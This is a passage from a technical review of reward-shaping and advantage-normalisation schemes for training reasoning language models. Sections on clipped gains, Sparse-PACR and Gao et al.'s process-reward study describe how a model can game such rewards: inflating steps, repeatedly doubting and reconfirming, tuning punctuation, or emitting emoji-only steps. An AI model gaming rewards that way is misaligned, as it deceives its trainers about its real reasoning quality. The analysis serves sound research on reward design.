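The tax is meant to reduce the reward more for longer segments, and less for progress from a weak position than for equal progress from a strong one. At γ_k = 0.9, a rise from 0.05 to 0.40 gives a reward of 0.31, while a rise from 0.55 to 0.90 gives 0.26.

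However, the preference for progress from a weak position has little effect on the average update. SHAPE uses the formula as a one-step advantage, so the potential before the segment is only a baseline, and its contribution averages to zero apart from small effects of the token weights. This leaves R + αγ_k Φ_k, which depends on the potential after the segment and on the segment's length.

Ai and colleagues report a shift in where progress comes from. Late in training, rises from a potential of 0 or 1/8 made up 44.4% of the gains under SHAPE and 40.6% under MRT, a related method with no length penalty. But they calculated these shares after adding a constant to all the average gains so that none was negative. The shares depend on the size of that constant, so the difference of 3.8 percentage points is hard to interpret.

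The preference for short segments remains after averaging, but it is small. For a given potential, length can reduce a segment's reward by at most α(1 − γ_min) = 0.03, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. If all eight forced answers are wrong, there is no penalty for writing more. A segment longer than L_ref is also penalized no more than one of exactly that length. The appendix's proof that the reward falls as a segment gets longer uses the formula without the lower limit γ_min, so it applies only up to L_ref.

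### What changing γ did in SHAPE's experiments

Ai and colleagues varied the discount factor while training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. They tested it on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, two sets of 30 competition problems. The table gives the average number of tokens per solution.

| Setting | Tokens, AIME 2024 | Tokens, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 8,772 | 8,109 |
| SHAPE with γ_k fixed at 0.9 | 6,955 | 6,610 |
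| SHAPE with γ_min = 0.95 | 6,340 | 5,769 |
| SHAPE with γ_min = 0.9 (default) | 6,164 | 5,425 |
| SHAPE with γ_min = 0.8 | 5,720 | 5,010 |
| SHAPE with γ_min = 0.7 | 4,580 | 3,920 |

A lower γ_min made solutions shorter on both tests, as the formula predicts. Using a fixed factor helps separate this effect from the rest of the method. When γ_k is 0.9 for every segment, the part of the credit that affects the average update is R + 0.27Φ_k, which has no token penalty. Solutions were still 21% shorter than GRPO's on AIME 2024 and 18% shorter on AIME 2025, which is about 70% and 56% of the reduction in length with full SHAPE.

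Most of the saving therefore seems to come from rewarding text after which the model can already answer correctly, not from the length-dependent discount. A run with γ_k fixed at 1 would test this directly, but Ai and colleagues don't report one.

Accuracy changed much less than length in most of these variants. The default scored 37.1% on AIME 2024, and three of the four alternatives scored between 36.3% and 37.6%. Each score averages 960 answers, 32 per problem, so sampling alone gives a standard error of up to 1.6 percentage points, and differences between training runs would add to that. These scores are too close to show that one setting in this range is more accurate than another.

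Ai and colleagues report that performance collapsed at γ_min = 0.7 because the discount penalty led the model to cut its reasoning short instead of solving the problem. They also give mathematical arguments that SHAPE does not sacrifice correctness in general and that a γ_min of 0.7 had to fail.

### Does a limit on α protect accuracy?

The argument for correctness is based on the sum of A_k over all segments of a solution. In a wrong solution, R is 0 and the shaping terms add at most α, so the total is at most α. In a correct solution, R is 1 for every segment, and the total is lowest, at 1 − α, when the solution has only one segment and its potential falls from 1 to 0. Every correct solution therefore has a higher total than every wrong one if α is below 0.5, and SHAPE sets α to 0.3.

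The method never uses these totals, because each segment gets its own A_k as an advantage. A similar bound holds for single segments. With α = 0.3, a segment of a correct solution has an advantage of at least 0.7, and a segment of a wrong solution has an advantage of at most 0.3.

Neither bound ensures that training favours the more accurate choice, because the model doesn't choose between a correct solution and a wrong one. It chooses a next segment that makes a correct solution more or less likely. Suppose the model can continue from a prefix in two ways, both of them short:

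| Next segment | Chance of eventual success | Forced answers correct | Average credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduces a substitution | 0.60 | 1 of 8 | 0.6375 |
| Continues directly | 0.50 | 4 of 8 | 0.650 |

Leaving out the baseline, the average credit is the chance of success plus 0.3 times the potential. The substitution leaves the model less able to answer immediately, so training favours the direct route even though it succeeds less often. The condition on α limits this effect. With α = 0.3, the favoured segment can be at most 30 percentage points less likely to succeed. The gap should usually be much smaller, because a prefix that supports correct forced answers also tends to have a good chance of success.

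### Must every improving step earn a positive reward?

In their argument about γ_min, Ai and colleagues require every segment that raises the potential to get a positive shaping reward, so γ_k must exceed Φ_(k−1)/Φ_k. With eight forced answers, the hardest case is a rise from 7/8 to 1, which needs a discount factor above 0.875. The default of 0.9 meets this requirement and 0.7 does not, so they call the collapse at 0.7 "mathematically inevitable".

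The shaping theorem has no such requirement, because a reward's effect depends on how it compares with the alternatives. Suppose γ_k = 0.7 and the potential is 5/8. A segment that raises the potential to 7/8 earns −0.0125, while a segment of the same length that leaves it unchanged earns −0.1875. The improving segment still earns 0.175 more. SHAPE also multiplies these rewards by 0.3 and adds R, so the improving segment's advantage in a correct solution is about 0.996.

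The threshold of 0.875 also depends on the number of forced answers. With sixteen, the hardest case would be a rise from 15/16 to 1, so the threshold would be 0.9375 and SHAPE's default would fail. With the exact probability instead of an estimate, improvements could be arbitrarily small, and no factor below 1 would pass. In the ablation, Ai and colleagues report a collapse only at a γ_min of 0.7, even though 0.8 is also below 0.875.

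Their other explanation, that the model cut its reasoning short, doesn't depend on the sign of the reward. Suppose a long segment gives a success probability and potential of 1, and a very short segment gives a slightly lower value v for both. With γ_min = 0.9, the long segment's credit is 1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 1.27 and the short one's is about 1.3v, so the short segment earns more if v is above 0.977. With γ_min = 0.7, the long segment's credit drops to 1.21, and the short one earns more if v is above 0.931. The lower γ_min therefore lets the model gain credit by giving up almost 7 percentage points of success for brevity, instead of about 2, and the model faces this choice at every segment. This could explain a serious loss of accuracy, but it doesn't make one inevitable.

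### Discounting the outcome reward instead

A program can also encourage short solutions by discounting the outcome reward itself. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, show when this preserves accuracy. If a policy succeeds with probability P and its successful solutions have an average length of L, then for γ close to 1 its expected discounted reward is approximately

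P(1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1))

As γ approaches 1, the penalty for length shrinks towards zero, so even a small difference in accuracy outweighs it and length only breaks ties between equally accurate policies. Ayoub and colleagues prove that, for any finite set of policies, this holds for every γ between some threshold and 1.

One of their examples shows that a discount factor below the threshold can favor a less reliable policy. One policy always succeeds but needs three or four steps, while another needs only two steps and sometimes fails. If the reliable policy takes three steps 80% of the time and the quick one succeeds 80% of the time, the reliable policy has the higher expected reward at γ = 0.9 (0.794 versus 0.72). At γ = 0.8, the quick policy has the higher expected reward (0.64 versus 0.614). Their expected rewards are equal at about γ = 0.83.

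The threshold depends on the questions and on which policies the model can represent, so a designer can't calculate it in advance for a real language model. The threshold is likely to be very close to 1 when the discount applies to each token. Over 3,000 tokens, a discount factor of 0.9999 leaves 74% of the reward, while 0.999 leaves 5%.

In their experiments with GRPO, Ayoub and colleagues discounted the correctness reward but not the formatting reward, and counted only reasoning tokens when computing the discount. Solutions became substantially shorter on several sets of mathematics problems, with the same accuracy as undiscounted training. Because shorter solutions use fewer tokens, they sampled more solutions during training to keep the total number of tokens comparable. The experiments therefore don't show whether accuracy would also be the same if both methods trained on the same number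 of solutions.

This approach is compatible with potential-based shaping, even with discount factors that depend on the length of each segment. The program has to multiply each segment's shaping reward by the factors of all the earlier segments. For three segments, this gives

(γ_1 Φ_1 − Φ_0) + γ_1(γ_2 Φ_2 − Φ_1) + γ_1 γ_2(γ_3 Φ_3 − Φ_2) = γ_1 γ_2 γ_3 Φ_3 − Φ_0

If the final potential is zero, only −Φ_0 remains. The preference for short solutions then comes entirely from the discounted outcome reward, and the potentials no longer affect how much accuracy the best policy gives up for brevity.

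## What does normalising gains within a group of answers change?

Before updating the model, PACR, MIG and A²TGPO normalise confidence gains across the solutions in a GRPO group. They subtract a reference value, such as the group mean, and divide by a measure of spread. Subtracting the mean from complete totals is harmless, but dividing by the spread changes how much each question, reward and step counts, and it can stop the intermediate confidences from cancelling.

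### Centring removes the starting confidence

With γ = 1, the gains of a solution add up to ℓ_T − ℓ_0. All solutions to a question share ℓ_0, so it disappears when the program subtracts the group mean:

(ℓ_T − ℓ_0) − (mean of ℓ_T − ℓ_0) = ℓ_T − mean of ℓ_T

The centred gains rank solutions by final confidence alone. Centring also removes any other shift that affects the whole group equally. If a probe phrase halves the probability of the reference answer after every solution, each ℓ_T falls by 0.693 and the centred values stay the same. But as Wang and colleagues point out, centring doesn't remove errors that differ between solutions, such as when a phrase lowers the probability only after solutions written in a certain style.

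The safest reference value is the leave-one-out mean, the average over the other solutions in the group. It doesn't depend on the solution being scored, so it is a baseline, and subtracting it leaves the expected update unchanged. The ordinary group mean includes the solution's own value. With eight solutions, subtracting the group mean gives exactly 7/8 of the leave-one-out result, so the expected update shrinks by one-eighth but keeps its direction.

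The starting confidence cancels only if it has the same weight in every solution's total. For questions about images, MIG multiplies each total by a gate between 0 and 1, which is lower when the reference answer is almost as probable with a blank image. If two solutions both raise the confidence from 0.10 to 0.90 but have gates of 0.9 and 0.5, their totals are 1.98 and 1.10, a gap of 0.88. With a starting confidence of 0.45, the gap would be only 0.28, so the gate matters more on questions where the model starts out unsure. Wang and colleagues apply the gate before normalising to favour solutions that depend on the image.

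### Dividing by the standard deviation reweights questions

If a model solves a question with probability p, the standard deviation of the outcome reward is √(p(1 − p)). This is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and about 0.22 at p = 0.05 or 0.95. In a large group, dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives a question that the model solves 5% or 95% of the time about 2.3 times the weight of one that it solves half the time.

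Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards changes the goal of training even without confidence gains. The updates maximise the average of 2 arcsin(√p) over questions instead of the average of p, where p is the probability of solving a question. Suppose one policy solves each of two questions 70% of the time, while another always solves the first and solves the second 38% of the time. The first policy has the higher average accuracy, at 70% against 69%, but the second has the higher average of the transformed values, at 2.24 against 1.98. The two goals conflict only across questions, because higher accuracy on a single question always raises its transformed value. Dr. GRPO, which Zichen Liu and colleagues proposed in 2025, leaves out this division and also stops dividing the loss by the length of the solution.

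Normalising each reward separately also changes the weight of confidence relative to accuracy from group to group. Suppose half the solutions in one group end with a confidence of 0.98 and half with 0.99, while in another group half end with 0.01 and half with 0.90. After division by the standard deviation, the confidence advantages are −1 and +1 in both groups, so a 1% difference in the first group counts as much as a ninety-fold difference in the second. If half the answers in each group are correct, one unit of log confidence has about 440 times as much weight, relative to a correct answer, in the first group as in the second.

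MIG normalises its process, format and accuracy rewards in this way. Wang and colleagues give the good reason that the size of the likelihood gains would otherwise determine how much the 0-or-1 rewards count. They also weight the process reward at only 0.01 and the other two at 1. In a group of eight with both correct and wrong answers, the normalised accuracy reward of a correct solution is at least 2 higher than that of a wrong one. Two normalised confidence totals can differ by at most 4, or 0.04 after weighting, so confidence cannot rank a wrong solution above a correct one if both have a valid format.

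Normalised confidence gains can still favour some solutions over others with the same outcome. When all eight answers are correct, the accuracy advantages are zero, but the confidence advantages keep their usual size even if the confidences differ only between 0.98 and 0.99. A process reward therefore has its full effect unless it is exactly constant, even if some of its variation is measurement noise.

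### Dense-PACR uses a different scale at each step

Dense-PACR, the step-by-step version of PACR, does not normalise whole solutions. For each step number k, the program collects the discounted sum of remaining gains, G_k, from every solution in the group. It then maps these returns to the range from 0 to 1:

A_k = (G_k − lowest G_k) / (highest G_k − lowest G_k)

The normalisation is min-max scaling. A solution that has already ended is given a return of 0. The program adds 0.1 times A_k to 0.9 times the centred outcome reward.

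This example uses γ = 1 and a group of three solutions that all start from a confidence of 0.10. In the first, the algebra solution, confidence goes to 0.20, 0.05, 0.40 and 0.90. The second goes to 0.30, 0.60 and 0.80 and then ends. The third goes to 0.05 and 0.02 and then ends. Each cell shows the return before the arrow and the scaled score after it.

| Step | First solution | Second solution | Third solution | Highest minus lowest |
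|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.197 → 1 | 2.079 → 0.97 | −1.609 → 0 | 3.807 |
| 2 | 1.504 → 1 | 0.981 → 0.78 | −0.916 → 0 | 2.420 |
| 3 | 2.890 → 1 | 0.288 → 0.10 | ended, 0 | 2.890 |
| 4 | 0.811 → 1 | ended, 0 | ended, 0 | 0.811 |

Before scaling, the difference between two successive returns is the gain of a single step. Step 2, which drops a minus sign, has a gain of 1.504 − 2.890 = −1.386. After scaling, steps 2 and 3 both score 1, so the difference is zero.

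Scaling also gives the final confidence a different weight at each step. In the raw returns, ℓ_T always has a weight of 1, so every step has the same endpoint reward. Scaling divides this weight by the number in the last column, which leaves 0.26 at step 1 and 1.23 at step 4. A unit of final log confidence then counts almost five times as much at the last step as at the first, so no single endpoint reward would produce these scores. If the divisors were fixed in advance, each step would still reward higher final confidence, but by a different amount. However, the divisors are computed from the same few solutions that the program is scoring.

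### Equal step numbers are not equal states

At step 3, the first solution has a confidence of 0.05 and is recovering from a mistake, while the second is already at 0.60. The second scores only 0.10, mainly because it has less left to gain. With leave-one-out centring, a poor match between states would add noise but no bias, because the other solutions' returns would still be a baseline. With min-max scaling, the mismatch also affects the divisor.

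In PACR, a step's number is a weak guide to how far a solution has progressed, because steps are roughly sentences. After ten sentences, one solution may contain only a restatement of the problem while another is halfway through the calculation.

A solution that has ended has no gains left to collect, so 0 is a natural value for its return. But when only one solution is still running, every other value in the group is a padded zero. The running solution then scores 1 if its remaining gain is positive, because that is the highest value in the group, and 0 if its remaining gain is negative, because that is the lowest. The size of the gain doesn't affect the score, so a last step that raises confidence from 0.900 to 0.901 gets the same score as one that raises it from 0.01 to 0.90. If one solution has thirty more steps than any other, the program scores all thirty this way, based only on whether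 confidence at the end is higher than it was before the step.

### Two descriptions of PACR's scaling

*PDCR*, a later paper by several of the same researchers about a method for questions about images, describes the scaling differently. In it, Yoon and colleagues write that PACR uses the lowest and highest returns across all steps in all solutions, rather than separately for each step number. In the example, the lowest return is −1.609 and the highest is 2.890, so the divisor is 4.500 for every return. The first solution's scores become 0.85, 0.69, 1.00 and 0.54.

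This version avoids several of the problems above. The difference between the scores for steps 2 and 3 is −0.31, which is the original loss of 1.386 divided by 4.500. Solutions that have ended don't need padding, and a lone surviving solution no longer scores 1 or 0 automatically. The lowest and highest values still depend on the sampled solutions. The two papers' results for PACR may come from different formulas.

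*PDCR* scales visual and textual steps separately. It compares each step's probability given the real image with its probability given a white one, and classifies as visual the steps that depend most on the image. These made up about 31% of steps in a labelled sample. Yoon and colleagues argue that if all steps shared one scale, the textual majority would set it and distort the scores of the visual steps.

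However, separate scales for visual and textual steps give the model an incentive to write whichever type scores higher for the same return. Suppose the returns run from −1 to 1 for visual steps and from −1 to 3 for textual ones. A return of 0.5 then scores 0.75 if the step is visual and 0.375 if it is textual. The prefix fixes a step's position in the answer before the model writes the step, but the step's type depends on what the model writes. The value that the program subtracts can therefore depend on what the model writes too, so it is not a baseline.

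An ablation compared this grouping with a random split of the steps. With a 3-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 45.2% for *PDCR*, 44.1% for the random split and 44.4% for PACR. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 52.9%, 52.3% and 52.2%. The random split scored about the same as PACR, so any benefit comes from which steps share a scale. The gaps are small, though, and the tables give no margin of error.

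### Does a purely positive signal avoid penalising steps?

Yoon and colleagues compared min-max scaling in PACR with leave-one-out centring, which gives below-average returns a negative advantage. In their training curves, leave-one-out learned faster at first but levelled off early, while min-max reached a higher final accuracy. They argue that negative advantages prune weaker steps too aggressively, whereas min-max scores only reward confidence growth and so let the model keep exploring.

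The sign alone cannot have this effect on the average update. The table shows two scoring methods applied to the earlier example. In that example, the model writes a good step with probability 0.7 and a poor one with probability 0.3, and the derivatives of the log-probability are 0.3 and −0.7.

| Score of the good step | Score of the poor step | Average update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.21 |
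| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.21 |

In both cases, the poor step becomes less probable by the same amount on average. With scores of 1 and 0 it never has a negative advantage, but each time the program reinforces the good step, the poor one loses probability because the two must add up to 1. (If the program divided the loss by the length of each solution, a constant positive score would matter, because it would favour short solutions. PACR builds on Dr. GRPO, which doesn't do this.)

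A positive offset can matter with few samples, but it seems more likely to reduce exploration than to sustain it. If two next steps are equally good and both score 1, training makes the model more likely to repeat whichever one it happens to sample. If the scores were centred to 0, neither step's probability would change.

The training curves could instead differ because of scale. At step 1 of the example, the leave-one-out advantages are +1.96, +1.79 and −3.75. The highest and lowest differ by 5.71, compared with 1 under min-max scaling. If both versions used the same weight of 0.1, confidence influenced training much more strongly at such steps in the leave-one-out version. Yoon and colleagues searched for good weights but do not report a separate search for leave-one-out. A stronger confidence reward might speed up early learning and then hold back accuracy, which would fit the curves.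 Where the remaining gains are tiny, min-max scaling enlarges them instead of shrinking them.

Min-max scores also limit the effect of rare failures, which can dominate a reward based on logarithms. In the earlier example, strategy A fails in one solution out of five, while the less accurate strategy B always ends with a confidence of 0.60. When A's failures left the correct answer a probability of one in a million, the log reward favoured B above a relative weight of about 0.08. PACR's relative weight is higher than that, at 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. In a group with five solutions from each strategy, min-max scaling of the totals gives A an average score of 0.80 and B an average of 0.96. This small lead for B raises the threshold to about 1.2.

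This benefit comes from a scale that depends on the sample's own value, not from positive signs. An extreme failure widens the scale by which the program divides its value. A direct test of the positivity explanation would keep the min-max scores but subtract the average score of the other solutions, so that about half the advantages become negative. If final accuracy stayed the same, positivity would not be the cause. Yoon and colleagues compare only the two original versions.

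### Scaling before or after the gains are added

MIG adds up the step rewards of each solution and then normalises the totals within a group. Solutions of different lengths don't need padding, and the order of the totals stays the same. But every reasoning token in a solution gets the same process advantage, so the default version of MIG doesn't credit individual steps, despite the method's name.

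*A²TGPO*, which trains models that search for documents over several turns, works in the opposite order. It first normalises each gain against those from the same turn in other solutions to the same question. It then adds up the remaining gains, divides the sum by the square root of their number, and adds the normalised outcome reward. An earlier method, IGPO, pooled the gains from all turns with the outcome rewards.

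*A²TGPO* criticises the pool because the first search usually brings the largest gain, so an average first search looks good and an average later one looks bad. If every solution had the same number of turns, these offsets would be baselines with no effect on the average update. They matter because the model chooses how often to search. The trained model averaged 3.45 searches on questions that need several pieces of evidence, and 72% of solutions made between two and four.

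Suppose almost every solution in a large group makes three searches, and the first raises confidence by 0.30 on average, the second by 0.10 and the third by 0.02. The table compares an average solution that stops after the first search with an average solution that makes all three. It leaves out the outcome reward and any division by the standard deviation.

| What the program subtracts | One search | Three searches |
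|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| The mean total, 0.42, from each total | −0.12 | 0 |
| The pooled mean, 0.14, from each gain | +0.16 | 0 |
| The mean for the same turn from each gain | 0 | 0 |

The solution with three searches ends with the higher confidence, and centring the totals preserves its lead of 0.12. Centring on the pooled mean reverses the order, because it subtracts 0.14 from the gain of each extra search, and the later searches gain less than that. Centring by turn removes this penalty but also removes the reward for the later gains, so the model can learn whether to search again only from the outcome reward. Centring by turn is therefore better than centring on the pooled mean, but it doesn't restore the telescoping total.

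Dividing each turn's gains by that turn's standard deviation prevents cancellation even when the number of turns is fixed. If an answer's gain is 0.10 below average in turn 2 and 0.10 above average in turn 3, the two deviations cancel. If the standard deviations are 0.10 and 0.05, division turns these deviations into −1 and +2, so a loss followed by an equal recovery earns a net reward of +1.

The square root is meant to keep the spread of the sums similar at every turn, and it makes the spread equal if the normalised gains are uncorrelated. But *A²TGPO* also argues that a very informative search leaves less for later ones to add, which would make the gains negatively correlated. If the average correlation were −0.1, a sum of six gains would have half the variance of a single gain after the division. The divisor also depends on how many more searches the model makes, so it isn't fixed when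 the model chooses its current search.

Turns are at least easier to compare than PACR's sentences. *A²TGPO* measured how much the content of turns overlapped between solutions to the same question, on a scale from 0 to 1. After training, the overlap averaged 0.62 for turns with the same number and 0.38 for turns with different numbers. For turns with the same number, it fell from 0.86 at turn 1 to 0.42 at turn 5, so the comparison gets weaker as solutions diverge.

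When only one solution reaches a turn, *A²TGPO* sets that solution's normalised gain to 0 and relies on the outcome reward, which is safer than PACR's automatic 1 or 0. The problem returns with two solutions because their normalised gains are always +1 and −1, whether the original gains were 0.50 and 0.10 or 0.021 and 0.020.

An ablation on a 4-billion-parameter model added the changes one at a time. Scores are average exact-match accuracy, in per cent.

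| Method | Questions needing several searches | Simpler questions |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 46.02 | 54.97 |
| IGPO, with pooled gains | 44.88 | 55.12 |
| Plus normalisation by turn | 46.27 | 55.58 |
| Plus division by the square root | 46.71 | 55.77 |
| Plus adaptive clipping | 48.06 | 56.44 |

On the harder questions, normalising gains by turn gave accuracy 1.39 points higher than pooling them, but only 0.25 points higher than GRPO, which uses no confidence gains. The last change, which allows larger policy updates on turns with above-average gains, accounts for about two-thirds of the final lead over GRPO on those questions. Each method's scores come from its checkpoint with the highest average, which tends to inflate them all, so a lead of 0.25 points is weak evidence that the normalised gains help on their own.

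## What happens when losses of confidence are clipped or ignored?

Some reward designs count rises in confidence but not falls. The simplest is positive-part clipping, which replaces every negative gain with zero so that a step never loses reward for making the correct answer less probable. In the algebra example, the confidence goes from 0.10 to 0.20, 0.05, 0.40 and 0.90. Clipping removes the loss of 1.386 from the dropped minus sign, and the other gains add up to

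0.693 + 2.079 + 0.811 = 3.583

The signed gains add up to only 2.197, and the difference is exactly the loss that clipping removed. The same holds for any solution:

sum of positive gains = ℓ_T − ℓ_0 + sum of all drops

Here each drop counts as a positive number, so if two solutions have the same first and last confidence, the one with more drops earns more reward. Each further fall from 0.20 to 0.05 and recovery to 0.20 adds ln 4, or 1.386. If the gains have a weight of 0.1, eight such cycles add 1.11, which is more than the reward of 1 for a correct answer. A model could collect this extra reward by repeatedly casting doubt on a correct line of working and then confirming it, much as the bicycle collected reward by riding in circles.

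The reward can also grow when confidence never actually falls. Suppose the log confidence stays constant throughout a solution, but each measurement of it has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2. About half the measured changes are then positive, and clipping keeps these while discarding the negative ones. The average reward is 0.11 per step, so the total after fifty steps without progress is 5.6.

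Unlike the signed total, the clipped total depends on how the program divides the text into steps. If it treats steps 2 and 3 of the algebra solution as one step, the drop offsets a gain within that step, and the clipped total falls from 3.583 to 2.197. Dividing the text more finely can raise the clipped total but never lower it, so clipping can reward the model for writing more, shorter steps.

Wang and colleagues compared several ways of combining a solution's confidences into one score, using the 84 arithmetic solutions from their test of log-probability against success rate. A score based on clipped gains had a rank correlation of 0.411 with estimated success, compared with 0.670 for the signed total.

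The formula for Dense-PACR adds up signed gains in confidence, so with γ = 1 a fall and an equal recovery cancel before the program rescales the returns. Dense-PACR therefore doesn't clip losses, although PACR's introduction describes the method as rewarding any positive change in confidence, which sounds like positive-part clipping. The other version, Sparse-PACR, discards the size of losses.

### An earlier case of paying for extra steps

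Researchers found a similar problem with process reward models, which score each step separately. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on the sum of these scores plus a reward for correct answers. The scores were positive even for useless steps, so every extra step added to the return. The model learned to write many short steps with no mathematical content, some just a single word or an emoji. In one published example the return reached 146, although no single step can score more than 1.

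Gao and colleagues proposed two fixes. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with zero. With η = 0.9, a step that scores 0.97 earns 0 and a step that scores 0.20 earns −0.70. Clip therefore keeps the penalties and drops the rewards, the reverse of positive-part clipping. Extra steps can no longer raise the return, but a long correct solution may receive more penalties than a short one.

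The second repair, Delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the score of the next step. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets nothing from the process reward model. For four steps with scores of 0.98, 0.97, 0.94 and 0.93, the rewards are

0.01 + 0.03 + 0.94 + 0 = 0.98

The total is always the first step's score, so repetition adds nothing. But the return-to-go from each later step, except the last, is that step's own score, so training still encourages those steps to score well. This mismatch arises because the usual update ignores earlier rewards on the assumption that later text can't affect them, but here each reward contains the score of a step that the model has not yet written.

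The table shows accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct. Sampling uses a temperature of 1.

| Training reward | Greedy accuracy (%) | Sampled accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Correct answers only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Plus raw step scores, after one epoch | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| Plus Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Plus Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
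| Plus Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

The repairs prevented a collapse, but the results were only about one percentage point better than training on correct answers alone. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) still lists meaningless repetition and extraneous reasoning among the common forms of reward hacking.

### Sparse-PACR counts gains and ignores their size

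Sparse-PACR avoids an unlimited total by rewarding the share of steps with a positive gain. The algebra solution, with three gains in four steps, scores 0.75 and makes the correct answer nine times more probable. A solution with nine gains of 0.01 and one loss of 5 scores higher, at 0.9, even though it makes the correct answer about 135 times less probable.

The score also rewards the model for how it divides its text, even when the mathematics stays the same. PACR's steps are roughly sentences, so the model controls their number through its punctuation. If it writes the last step of the algebra solution as five sentences that each raise the confidence slightly, seven of the eight steps have a positive gain and the score rises from 0.75 to 0.875. The model can also hide a loss by putting a mistake and its correction in the same sentence.

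Yoon and colleagues chose this score because it separated good reasoning from bad in existing models' solutions. Among solutions with correct answers, those that GPT-5 judged logically coherent had a larger share of positive gains than those that reached the answer through flawed or irrelevant steps. However, once training rewards the share itself, a high share may reflect punctuation more than coherence.

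The damage is limited because the share can't exceed 1. If Sparse-PACR weights the outcome reward at 0.9 and the share at 0.1, like those reported for PACR's step-by-step version, a correct solution earns at least 0.9 and a wrong one at most 0.1. A less accurate policy can still have a higher expected reward, but only if its accuracy is at most 11 percentage points lower. The share has the most influence when all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong, because the outcome reward then gives no signal.

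### Capping large gains favours small steps

A program can also limit how much a single step earns, for example by capping each gain at 1 and leaving losses unchanged. The step that introduced Vieta's formulas in PACR's example had a gain of 4.83, so it would earn only 1. If the model spread the same insight over five steps with gains of 0.966 each, it would earn the full 4.83. The cap therefore rewards a gradual explanation more than a single decisive step, even when both end at the same confidence.

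If only gains are capped, no step earns more than its true gain, so the total reward can't exceed ℓ_T − ℓ_0 and the model can't earn a positive reward by losing confidence and regaining it. Capping losses in the same way removes this protection. Suppose one step lowers the confidence from 0.60 to 0.03, a loss of 3.0 in log confidence, and three steps then restore it with gains of almost exactly 1 each. With a limit of 1 in both directions, the fall is scored as −1 and the recovery as about +3, so the model receives a net reward of about 2 for returning to a confidence of 0.60.

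Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, use a cap in DialogGRPO, a method that trains models to ask questions when a user's request is incomplete. The immediate reward for a question is

α × min(number of missing details it recovers, δ_max)

The limit δ_max is meant to prevent one very productive question from dominating the comparison with other candidate questions. The method counts pieces of information, not changes in answer confidence, but adding up its rewards would create the same incentive. With a limit of two, one question that recovers four details would earn 2α, while two questions that recover two details each would earn 4α in total.

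DialogGRPO avoids this by comparing candidate questions at a single point in the conversation instead of summing capped rewards across it. Each question's score is its capped reward plus an estimate of how well the conversation will end, minus a penalty for every turn. The question that recovers four details ties with the one that recovers fewer on the capped part, but scores higher on the estimate because it leaves fewer turns. The cap is therefore much less risky there than in a sum of confidence gains.

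### MIG pays only for new records

MIG also ignores losses, but it doesn't pay twice for the same progress. The program keeps a record h_k of the highest log confidence so far, starting with h_0 = ℓ_0. A step earns reward only for the amount by which it beats the record:

g_k = max(0, ℓ_k − h_(k−1))

The table compares this rule with signed and clipped gains in the algebra example. The comparison uses a one-token answer, so MIG's division by answer length has no effect.

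| k | p_k | Signed gain | Positive gain only | Gain over the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | +0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.05 | −1.386 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.40 | +2.079 | 2.079 | 0.693 |
| 4 | 0.90 | +0.811 | 0.811 | 0.811 |
| Total | | +2.197 | 3.583 | 2.197 |

Step 3 raises the confidence from 0.05 to 0.40, but it earns only the part above the earlier record of 0.20.

The total is always the peak log confidence minus the starting one. To prove this, consider a single step. If ℓ_k is above the old record, the new record is ℓ_k, and the step earns the difference between the two. If ℓ_k is not above the old record, the record stays the same and the step earns nothing. In both cases g_k = h_k − h_(k−1), so the sum telescopes:

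g_1 + g_2 + … + g_T = h_T − h_0 = (highest ℓ_k) − ℓ_0

A log probability can't exceed zero, so the total lies between 0 and −ℓ_0, which is 2.303 in the example. Falls and recoveries below the record add nothing to the total, however many there are.

Wang and colleagues introduce the record to stop what they call "pump-and-dump", in which a solution first lowers the confidence and then earns reward for restoring it. They attribute this problem to raw likelihood differences, but signed differences cancel over a fall and a recovery, so a solution can increase its total reward this way only if the program clips the losses.

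Using the record gives a different total from signed gains only when the model never recovers a loss of confidence. Suppose the confidence goes from 0.10 to 0.90 and then ends at 0.20. MIG's total is ln 9, or 2.197, while the net gain is ln 2, or 0.693. The last step divides the probability of the correct answer by 4.5, but MIG does not penalize it.

MIG gives the same process advantage to every reasoning token in a solution, so text after the peak is rewarded too. This matters most when every answer in a group is wrong. If one solution reaches a confidence of 0.90 and then makes a mistake that ruins it, while the others never exceed 0.20, it still has the highest total process reward, which reinforces the mistake along with the good steps. The accuracy reward can't correct this because it is the same for the whole group.

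Across the 84 arithmetic solutions, the record total and the signed total had nearly the same rank correlation with estimated success (0.671 and 0.670). This suggests that confidence usually ended at or near its peak. The final log confidence had a higher correlation, 0.827, although it would rank solutions within a GRPO group exactly as the signed total does.

Measurement noise still raises the scores of long solutions, but much less than with clipped gains. With the same random error as before and no real progress, the expected record total is about 0.32 after ten steps and 0.45 after fifty, compared with 1.1 and 5.6 for clipped gains. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that longer solutions have more chances to set a record by luck. They decided against dividing the total by the number of steps because a harmless detour would then lower the score.

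Wang and colleagues write the reward as a difference of potentials. Their state includes both the text and the record h_k, which is the highest log confidence so far, and the potential is h_k itself. For a fixed model, the prefix already determines h_k, and every step reward on text can be written as a difference of potentials anyway. The important quantity is the final potential, which here is the peak log confidence and differs between solutions.

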